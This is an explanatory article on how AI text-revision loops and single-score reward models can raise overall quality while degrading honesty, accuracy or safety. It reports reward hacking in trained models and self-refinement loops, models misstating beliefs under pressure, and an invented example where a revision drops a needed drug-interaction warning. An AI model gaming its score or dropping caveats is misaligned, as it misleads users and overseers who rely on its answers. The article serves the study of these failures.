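# Edits that improve one value while quietly degrading another

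## How models revise text and how one score judges the result

A revision, or edit, is a changed version of an existing text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, revise text when a person asks for a better version, or when a program has the model criticise and rewrite its own answer before anyone reads it. In both cases, the usual measure of success is a single score for overall quality, which may come from people, from a model trained to predict people's judgements, or from an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares texts). An edit can raise this score while making the text less honest, less accurate or less safe, in which case it is called a mixed edit.

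People often use chatbots to revise text. A 2025 study of ChatGPT use, excerpted in National Review, classed 40% of work-related messages in June 2025 as writing, and about two-thirds of all writing messages were requests to change the user's own text. David Deming, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of this "writing" consists of jobs like summarising documents, cutting 1,000 words to 800, or translating. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, were requests for some form of refinement.

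### The critique-and-revise loop

Programs that revise text usually run a critique-and-revise loop. A model writes a draft in response to a request. A critic, which can be the same model, another model or a person, comments on the draft, and a model uses the comments to rewrite it. A judge scores the new version, and a rule determines whether to keep it or revise again.

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known early form. One model does all the work, with no extra training. Write $x$ for the request, $M$ for the model and $y_0$ for the draft. At each step $t$ the model produces feedback on the last version and then a new version:

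$$f_t = M(x,\, y_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = M(x,\, y_{t-1},\, f_t)$$

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the output stops improving noticeably, according to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers methods that use more computation when answering. Neither condition checks whether the latest rewrite made something else worse. Other systems run a similar loop but give the critic different instructions. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gives the critic a written list of principles.

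The brief matters a good deal because models are much better at fixing faults a critic has named than at finding faults unaided. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. When models revised their own answers over five turns without guidance, most barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of 2025, gained 1.8 percentage points. When told which criteria its answers had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth turn, a gain of almost 80 points. Newer models may do better alone. But a model that follows feedback this closely will also make whatever changes a badly chosen critique calls for.

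### HelpSteer3: a trained critic and a trained editor

Self-Refine uses a general-purpose model with no specific training in criticising or editing. For *HelpSteer3*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each task. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries read models' answers and wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on each. Every comment began with a judgement that the answer was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. A separate group then rewrote answers to address those comments. The team trained the feedback model on comments about 81,642 answers and the edit model on rewrites of 14,461 answers.

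When the system runs, one model drafts an answer and the feedback model generates ten comments on it. The system discards any comment that calls the answer perfectly helpful, since it gives the edit model nothing to do, and sends that model at most three of the others.

The first version of that edit model copied the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback named clear faults. Wang and colleagues fixed this with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores came from a reward model trained on pairs of edits. In every pair, the winner was a good edit, and the loser was either an edit that strayed from the feedback or the original answer unchanged. This was reasonable because the team had already set aside answers that needed no work, but it left the training data with no cases where the answer should have stayed the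 same.

One published example shows what "good" meant. The prompt was "Tourism marriage", and the draft was a long list of points about destination weddings. An annotator complained that the point about "unique experiences" was unnecessary. The good edit deleted it. The bad edit did too, but it also dropped a point about the local economy and added that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic wedding abroad to avoid difficult paperwork. That advice might help someone planning such a wedding, but it counted against the edit because it was outside the feedback.

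The feedback guides the revisions, and in HelpSteer3 it was about helpfulness in general. The team asked annotators to comment on the "overall helpfulness" of each response and prompted the feedback model to do the same. Annotators could raise factual errors as part of this, and the team encouraged them to check facts online where necessary, but there were no separate questions about honesty or safety. Safety also had little chance to come up because the team had filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses.

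One pass of feedback and editing raised the system's score from 85.0 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which an LLM judge compares each answer with a reference model's. With several drafts, more feedback and a selection model to pick the final answer, the score reached 92.7. A small test with human judges had more mixed results. On 44 usable prompts, they preferred the edited system's answer 16 times, preferred the plain model's 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. Their comments credited the improvements mainly to better factuality, coherence and conciseness, which supports the method. But the judges gave overall preferences, so the 16 preferred answers could include some that became much clearer while losing a caveat they needed.

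The same edits can raise one overall score without raising another. When Wang and colleagues had the general model write its own feedback and edits, answers grew from about 2,200 characters to nearly 3,600. The score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of simpler requests, rose from 57.6 to 64.6, while the Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 84.6, which is within the margin of error.

### The attributes behind "better"

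When a reader calls one version of a text better than another, they may be thinking of any of several qualities. An attribute is one of these qualities, which a judge can score separately from the others.

*Factual accuracy* is whether a text's statements are true. *Honesty* is whether the text fairly represents what its author knows or believes, including how sure the author is. People and benchmarks often conflate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates them using the truth $T$, the model's belief $B$ and its statement $S$. It measures accuracy by comparing $B$ with $T$, and honesty by comparing $S$ with $B$. A lie is a statement that differs from the belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

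It is debatable whether a language model believes anything in the human sense, so Ren and colleagues used consistency to identify $B$. They first put each model in a situation with an incentive to misstate a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Only consistent answers counted as a belief. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the pattern may not hold for current ones, but a more accurate model can still misreport its beliefs.

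These definitions need two adjustments to fit edits. First, accuracy has to compare $S$ with $T$ directly, because readers need the statements in a revised text to be true. Second, deception by omission has to count, because an editor can mislead by deleting text. MASK leaves it out and counts only explicit falsehoods. If an editor deletes "it depends", every remaining sentence may be defensible, but the text as a whole conveys more certainty than its author had.

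*Helpfulness* is how well a text meets the reader's need. A judge can usually record only perceived helpfulness, the impression a text gives before anyone has acted on its advice. *Safety* is how far a text avoids contributing to harm to the reader or others. *Style* covers tone, clarity, order and length, but not what the text claims. *Fidelity* is how far a revision keeps the meaning of the text or source it works from. Fidelity can conflict with accuracy. For example, a translator who silently corrects a false date in the original makes the text more accurate but less faithful.

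### How a reward model learns one number

A reward model is trained to predict how good people or other judges would find a text. In the standard design, it takes a request and an answer and outputs one number, the scalar reward. People don't give absolute scores very reliably, so developers commonly show them two answers and ask which is better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common forms of human feedback.

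To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If the reward model gives answers $a$ and $b$ to request $x$ the scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

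Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. For each pair with winner $a_w$ and loser $a_l$, it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big)$, which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward models of this type.

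The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of worth. This hardly matters when picking the best of several edits, since a reward model only has to get the ranking right, as Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

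The problem with mixed edits starts earlier, when judges record which version they prefer but not why. Suppose ten people compare a draft with its revision and seven prefer the revision. The score lead that best fits these votes is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The seven may have liked the tone while the other three noticed a missing warning, or the seven may have found the revision more accurate while the three found it dull. The training data are identical in both cases, so the network learns the same thing from them.

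RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, describes preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number". It contrasts this with a theorem von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, which shows that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms, such as never ranking options in a circle, acts as if maximising a single utility function. The lecture says real annotators mostly fail these conditions, because their preferences drift during labelling and shift with the framing of the question. Preferences with several dimensions can still satisfy the axioms. Someone choosing a flat, for example, can trade rent against size consistently, but the resulting number doesn't show what was traded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss of information as "scalar collapse" among the known limits of Bradley–Terry reward models, and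 suggests models with several outputs as one remedy.

### A mixed edit in numbers

An attribute change is an attribute's score after an edit minus its score before it. A mixed edit is a revision that raises the single score but lowers at least one attribute's score.

In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood pressure tablet, without naming the tablet. The draft replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, that the answer depends on the tablet, and that a pharmacist should check. A critic finds this hesitant and a little cold. The revision is a friendly, confident "yes". The scores, also invented, are out of 10, and the single score is their unweighted average.

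| Attribute | Draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Perceived helpfulness | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Safety | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Style | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **7.0** | **+0.5** |

The medical details in the draft are real. University of Michigan Health's *High Blood Pressure* lists ibuprofen among the over-the-counter medicines that people with high blood pressure may need to avoid, because they can raise blood pressure or stop blood pressure tablets working properly. The kidney risk depends on which tablets a person takes. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines* warns against combining anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen with both a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two common types of blood pressure medicine. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* reports a significantly higher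 risk of sudden kidney failure when ibuprofen is taken with ramipril, a widely used ACE inhibitor.

The "yes" is therefore wrong for a user on ramipril, though a user on some other tablet might take the ibuprofen without harm. Honesty falls in both cases because the model included the qualification in its draft, then answered in the revision as if there were none. Perceived helpfulness rises because the user wanted an answer and got one.

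The individual marks are debatable. If a stricter judge gave the revision 4 for safety, the average would stay at 6.5. But with the marks in the table, a loop that keeps any version with a higher average keeps the "yes", and the next round of critique starts from a text that no longer mentions kidneys.

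## Why a rising total can hide a falling part

The confident "yes" about ibuprofen gained half a point overall because its gains in helpfulness and style added up to more than its losses in honesty and safety. Suppose a text has $k$ attributes and an edit changes attribute $i$ by $\Delta_i$. If the single score $S$ is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, it changes by the weighted sum of the attribute changes:

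$$\Delta S = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\Delta_i$$

Combining several scores into one number is called scalarisation. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for weighing competing goals, credits the weighted-sum version to Zadeh in 1963.

Each pair of weights sets an exchange rate. An edit that costs one point of attribute $i$ leaves the total unchanged if it gains $w_i/w_j$ points of attribute $j$. With equal weights, one point of style makes up for one point of honesty. Now give honesty a weight of 0.4, perceived helpfulness 0.3, safety 0.2 and style 0.1. It takes four points of style to make up for one of honesty, and the total falls:

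$$0.4(-3) + 0.3(+3) + 0.2(-2) + 0.1(+4) = -0.3$$

The verdict has reversed, although the text and the marks have not changed. If the other three attributes split the remaining weight equally, the verdict reverses once honesty's weight exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because a weight's effect depends on how widely the scores vary. If a judge gives nearly every text 7 or 8 for honesty but spreads style marks from 2 to 9, style will decide most comparisons. A reward model trained on overall preferences has no explicit weights for each attribute, but its scores still trade attributes against each other, at rates that nobody chose and that may vary between requests.

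*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of AI search agents, weights its scores with a view to how much one can make up for the other. An agent could earn up to 1 point for its answer and up to 1 for its progress in finding the right documents, with the second score multiplied by 0.25. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, however good the search. But a better search can still outweigh a smaller drop in answer quality. An answer worth 0.6 with a perfect search scores 0.85, which beats an answer worth 0.8 with no search progress.

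### How often a better total includes a loss

A simple model gives a baseline for how common mixed edits would be. In this model, every weight is positive and the $k$ attribute changes are independent. Each change is symmetric about zero, so a rise of any size is as likely as an equal fall, and varies continuously, so none is exactly zero.

A weighted sum of independent, symmetric changes is itself symmetric, so the total rises in half of all edits. All $k$ attributes rise together with probability $2^{-k}$, and when they do, the total must rise too. Among edits with a rising total, the share that raises everything is therefore $2^{-k} \div \tfrac{1}{2} = 2^{1-k}$. The rest lower at least one attribute:

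$$P(\text{some } \Delta_i < 0 \mid \Delta S > 0) = 1 - 2^{1-k}$$

Suppose an edit changes each attribute independently, and a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size. If the weighted total rises, the chance that at least one attribute fell is 50% for two attributes, 75% for three and 87.5% for four. These figures hold for any positive weights.

Real edits don't fit these assumptions, because a competent editor improves most attributes more often than not. If each of four attributes independently rises 80% of the time, all four rise in 41% of edits, so at most 59% of the edits with a rising total can be mixed.

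The share of mixed edits also depends on how the attributes are correlated, and it falls as the correlation rises. If the changes in two attributes follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation $\rho$, the share is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This gives 67% when $\rho$ is −0.5, 33% when it is 0.5, and 14% when it is 0.9. With four attributes, each pair correlated at 0.5, the share is 60%.

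Datasets of paired answers offer a rough check on how common mixed revisions are. If we treat the answer with the higher total as a revision of the other, the revision is mixed exactly when some attributes score higher in one answer and some score higher in the other. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happens. In BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different answers in 53.83% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if the two were independent. In HelpSteer, a forerunner of HelpSteer3, the figure was 11.86% with three attributes and 17.94% with five, compared with the 75% and about 94% expected under independence.

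HelpSteer's attributes include helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which probably tend to rise and fall together. Its low figures may also be partly due to how Li and colleagues converted the dataset into preferences. Neither dataset consists of edits, so the percentages don't apply directly to edits. But the contrast suggests that the choice of attributes matters more than their number. The count also gives a drop of a tenth of a point in tone the same weight as the loss of a medical warning, so it doesn't measure how much harm mixed edits do.

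### Outweighed, left out or averaged away

In the ibuprofen example, the total includes the fall in honesty, but larger gains outweigh it. The fall is visible in the four separate marks, and a different set of weights would have stopped the edit. The same thing can happen gradually when a developer trains a model on a combined score. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step lowers an attribute if it covaries negatively with the total.

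If the score had covered only perceived helpfulness and style, the edit would have gained 3.5 points instead of 0.5. The score would not have reflected the losses in honesty and safety, whatever the weights on the two remaining values.

A loss can also disappear in an average over many edits, even when someone measures the attribute on its own. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 revised answers and finds the same accuracy as before. The loop may have left every fact unchanged, or it may have corrected 80 wrong answers and spoiled 80 right ones. To find these losses, the developer has to count gains and losses separately.

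### What happens to an attribute nobody scores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a formal theory of omission. It models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a machine whose score covers $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The machine's score, called the proxy, rises with each attribute it covers and does not depend on the others.

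A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and each attribute $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. The machine raises the proxy as far as these limits allow. Because $C$ rises with every attribute, the machine eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute that counts toward the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the state would not be final.

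The minimum might be tolerable, so a further theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the damage to have no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. For any utility level, however low, full optimisation then ends at or below it, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

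Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it, given some technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of constraint used up:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each sensitivity shrinks towards zero without ever increasing as its attribute grows, and the rate at which $C$ rises with each attribute, $\partial C/\partial s_i$, stays above some positive number.

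"Consequences of Misaligned AI" simulates a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system optimizes a proxy that covers only the first two. The designer's utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. It ends up lower than it started whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

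For a text, the scarce resource could be length. If an answer can have at most 100 words and nobody scores caveats, a 15-word caveat takes space that could hold something that earns points. But the theorem describes the end point of unlimited optimisation, and a single edit is far from that. It also assumes that the machine can always turn a loss in an ignored attribute into a gain in a scored one, which it often can't. Deleting a caveat won't raise the helpfulness score if the judge values the caveat, and fixing a typo doesn't use up anything needed for safety. The theorem gives a good reason to expect unscored attributes to decline under optimisation pressure, but no estimate of how fast.

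The result also depends on the machine optimising a fixed proxy without intervention. If the machine holds constant every attribute that the proxy ignores, and the proxy values the others as the person would, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. HelpSteer3's edit model was trained with a crude version of this restriction, a penalty for changes that strayed from the feedback. It is crude because it limits only which parts of a text change, and deleting one phrase that the feedback mentioned can still make the text less honest.

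The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person gains, at least for small steps, if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment and the machine doesn't waste resources. The person then has to replace the proxy before the machine moves too far.

A later paper, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It builds on a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom of an employer who delegates several tasks to one worker. It starts from five assumptions, including that quality has many dimensions and that evaluation is finite, and derives that an optimised AI system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses. The paper treats this as a stable outcome of the incentives, whatever the training method. On this account, adding one missing attribute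 to the score would help with that attribute but not with the others still missing.

### Whether a correct score already prices the loss

So far, every fall in an attribute has counted as a loss, but the user may want to give up some of one attribute to gain more of another. Someone who asks a chatbot to cut 1,000 words to 800 has asked for less detail. If a score reflects exactly how this user would trade detail against brevity, a higher total means a better text for them, even if it is less detailed.

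The general version of this argument comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward may be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. This is mainly a claim about where abilities come from, but it relies on a single number to represent the goal. The paper says that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a general solution would cover.

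Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. Methods built for several rewards can therefore handle one, but not vice versa. They also argued that a system that tracks objectives separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while a system that has only received the total has no basis for doing so. A system that tracks objectives separately can also explain what it gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced, while a system with one score can report little more than that its choice scored highest.

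They also argue that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic ordering in which honesty always comes first and style only breaks ties. This is true when scores can take any value on a continuous scale. With whole marks from 0 to 10, though, the formula $11 \times \text{honesty} + \text{style}$ represents this ordering, because ten points of style can't make up for one of honesty. The objection is therefore weaker for texts, which judges usually mark this way.

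*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly when a single reward is enough to represent a person's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that for a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. For rewards that arrive step by step, the paper adds an axiom about how preferences carry over time.

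Some sensible-sounding rules for handling several objectives break these axioms, although having several objectives doesn't in itself break them. One such rule is to maximise the average of one attribute while keeping the average of another above a threshold. For example, a developer might want the most helpful editing system whose average safety change is not negative.

| System | Average helpfulness change | Average safety change |
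|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 |
| B | +3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +2 |

The developer prefers A to B because B breaks the safety rule. If each system instead handles half the requests and C handles the other half, A with C averages +0.5 for helpfulness and +1 for safety, while B with C averages +1.5 and +0.5. Both combinations satisfy the rule, so the developer now prefers B with C, which is more helpful. This switch violates independence. No score that gives each edit a fixed value and averages over all edits can reproduce both preferences, because if A's average is higher than B's, it stays higher when both are mixed equally with C.

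The developer's rule looks unwise in the example because it lets C's safe edits offset B's unsafe ones. Setting a minimum for each text avoids that, and a single score can approximate this by giving a very low value to any text below the minimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops the threshold approach for language models, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable limits.

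For edits, Silver and colleagues are right that a single score can account for many trade-offs. The right score is hard to find, though, because preference votes don't show what was lost in the winning text. Users also need trade-offs weighted differently. Someone polishing a birthday speech may happily give up precision for charm, but someone asking about medicine usually won't. Even with the right score, the user doesn't know that a trade-off was made, so Vamplew and colleagues' point about explanation still applies.

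### Good compromises that a weighted sum misses

Many trades are unnecessary because a different edit could be a Pareto improvement, a change that raises at least one attribute and lowers none. A better revision of the ibuprofen draft might keep the warning, drop the stiff tone and ask which tablet the user takes. If this revision kept honesty and safety at 8 and raised perceived helpfulness to 7 and style to 8, it would be a Pareto improvement. Its average of 7.75 would also be higher than the 7.0 of the confident "yes", so even someone using the equal-weight score would choose it if it were among the candidates.

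Li and colleagues automated the search for such texts. When two answers each won on a different attribute, their system generated new candidates, reviewed each against every attribute, revised it, and kept only those that beat both originals on every attribute score. Training on these raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0 points over the comparison methods. Because the system filtered candidates using its own reward estimates, some that appeared to improve on every attribute probably did not. Still, the result suggests that many conflicts come from the two texts being compared, not from the attributes themselves.

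In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) caution against discarding conflicting pairs altogether, because they found that such pairs can carry useful training information.

The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one attribute without losing on another. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that choosing the highest weighted total always gives an option on this front if every weight is positive. But some options on the front don't have the highest total under any weights.

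Three invented revisions show how. Revision A scores 9 for honesty and 2 for style, B scores 2 and 9, and C scores 5 and 5. Neither A nor B beats C on both attributes, and many readers would choose C. With weight $w$ on honesty and $1-w$ on style, the totals are

$$S_A = 2 + 7w, \qquad S_B = 9 - 7w, \qquad S_C = 5$$

At $w = 0.5$, A and B both score 5.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more. C never wins because, on a graph, it lies just below the straight line joining A and B, and a weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge. Tuning the weight carefully doesn't help, because the choice jumps from B to A as $w$ passes one half. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same jump between extremes on a front that curves inwards.

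A different formula can select C. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each attribute falls short of an ideal and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 10 for both attributes and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 8 points for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so the formula selects C. The problem therefore comes from linear weighting rather than from using a single score.

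But if A is the original draft, moving to C improves the Chebyshev score while cutting honesty from 9 to 5. Any score that combines the attributes into one number has this weakness. When each of two texts is better at something, one will have a better score unless they tie, and editing the other into it will count as an improvement despite the loss. To block the loss in both directions, a rule has to compare the attributes one at a time. A non-regression rule, for example, rejects an edit if any measured attribute gets worse by more than a set tolerance.

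## What happens when one score is optimised repeatedly

A mixed edit harms one text, but developers often optimise the same score repeatedly, either by training a model to write higher-scoring answers or by revising a text over several rounds. Each step starts from the result of the last, so small losses can add up.

### The covariance law

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, a scorer gives each answer a total, and training makes the high scorers more likely. Lu and Jiang worked out what one such step does to each attribute. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the answer's combined score. A step of size $\eta$ changes the probabilities to

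$$p^{+}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, s(x,y)}$$

Of all possible changes, this one gives the best balance between raising the average score and staying close to the current model. If $a_i(x,y)$ is the answer's score on attribute $i$, the average of that attribute changes by

$$\Delta \bar{a}_i = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(a_i,\, s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

When steps are small, the last term is negligible, so a step raises an attribute if its covariance with the combined score is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive when answers with above-average combined scores also tend to be above average on the attribute, and negative when they tend to be below average.

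Suppose half of a model's answers to a medical question include a necessary warning and half leave it out. The answers score 1 for safety with the warning and 0 without it. But the scorer likes the shorter answers better, and gives them 0.6 overall against 0.4 for the others. Both averages are 0.5, so the covariance is

$$\tfrac12(1-0.5)(0.4-0.5) + \tfrac12(0-0.5)(0.6-0.5) = -0.05$$

With a step of size 1, average safety should fall from 0.50 to 0.45 under the law. The exact calculation gives the same result, because the share of answers without the warning becomes $e^{0.6}/(e^{0.6}+e^{0.4})$, about 55%. Each further step multiplies the odds against the warning by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22. After ten steps, 88% of answers lack the warning, and after twenty, 98% do. By then the average total has risen from 0.50 to just under 0.60, while average safety has fallen to 0.02.

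If the total is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term for each attribute:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j)$$

The term with $j = i$ is the attribute's own variance times its weight, which can't be negative. An attribute therefore falls only if its negative covariances with the others outweigh this term. That term is small when the attribute's marks barely vary, even if its weight is large. The covariances also depend on the answers the model currently gives, so an attribute can rise early in training and fall later under the same score.

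### Tests of nine ways to combine scores

Lu and Jiang tested nine scalarisation methods, including equal weights, weights that change during training and a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula. Their main test used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and scored each response 0 or 1 on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A response was accurate if its final answer was right, concise if it was shorter than the running average in training, and clear if it had a marked final answer and visible steps, such as numbered items or words like "first" and "then".

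With equal weights, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached about 50% accuracy early in training and then fell to 36%, still far above the 2% it started with. Over the whole run, its responses shrank from 989 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113, and clarity rose to 99%. When trained for accuracy alone, the model finished at 53.5%, which was 6 points below its peak rather than 14. Most of the decline under equal weights therefore came from also training on the other two scores.

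The loss was more serious for a version of the model that could already follow instructions. Its accuracy fell from 48% to between 38% and 46% under all but one of the methods. In a summarisation test with equal weights, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The score for covering the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while the score for faithfulness rose. The faithfulness score measured the share of the summary that matched the reference, so a very short summary could score well while omitting most of the reference.

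The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, equal weighting was the only one of the nine methods to show this kind of loss. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near easy, lopsided solutions when a model gives little probability to the best answer. Their theory relies on quantities that take too much computation to calculate for real language models, so developers can't yet use it to identify which models are at risk.

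The covariance law does not explain every loss. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell 14 points from its peak, even though accuracy had a negative covariance with the total for fewer than 1% of training prompts. The law describes one small, idealised step, and a positive covariance at each measured training step did not guarantee good test results hundreds of steps later.

### What COVER recovered

The same paper proposes a remedy called COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting. After each batch of answers, it measures how each attribute covaries with the weight that training is giving to each answer. It keeps a moving average $\bar{c}_i$ of this covariance and compares it with a target $c_i^*$. If the average is below the target, COVER raises the attribute's weight:

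$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\kappa \max(0,\; c_i^* - \bar{c}_i)}$$

Here $\kappa$ controls how fast the weight grows. If every attribute meets its target, the weights stay as they are.

On MATH-500, the highest target Lu and Jiang tried raised the small Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5% and reduced the drop from its peak accuracy from 14.9 points to 10.1, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Targets within the covariance's normal range made no real difference. The successful target was so high that the average never reached it, so COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy until it made up 74% of the total. Much of the benefit may come from giving accuracy more weight. But in a test of instruction following, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave a lower score for obeying instructions (0.68 against 0.71), so the timing of the weight changes may matter as well.

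COVER works best when an attribute declines gradually. It failed on the summaries, whose coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps.

### Training on one learned score

In those experiments each attribute had its own rule, so the researchers could see when it declined, but a reward model trained on overall preferences doesn't show changes in individual attributes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model against such reward models for 200 steps, once for counselling and once for short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

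The reward kept rising in both cases, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.39 for counselling and from 58.9 to 56.0 for stories. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. Scores fell on all five parts of the counselling benchmark, including clinical accuracy, from 3.66 to 3.54, and communication quality, from 3.29 to 2.52.

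Some of the damage was invisible in any single answer. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A patient might well mind getting the same opening in most replies, but a judge who sees only one reply has no reason to mark it down.

Baldo and colleagues responded with a method that looks at many answers together. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for habits that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and writes penalties for them. Each penalty takes 0.5 off the reward of any answer that shows the habit. Models trained this way scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks, at 3.84 for counselling and 60.8 for stories.

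### Loops that change only the text

A critique-and-revise loop doesn't change the model, but it can still push a text towards whatever the judge scores highly. The classic demonstration is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which a model revised each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model, with different instructions, acted as judge. It scored each draft from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. Three human readers with a background in the humanities marked each essay using the same rubric.

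With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's overall scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Only conventions kept improving in both sets of scores. The human scores for depth, details and style levelled off after one revision or declined in the later rounds. An essay could therefore end up with better grammar but a weaker voice while the judge's scores rose steadily.

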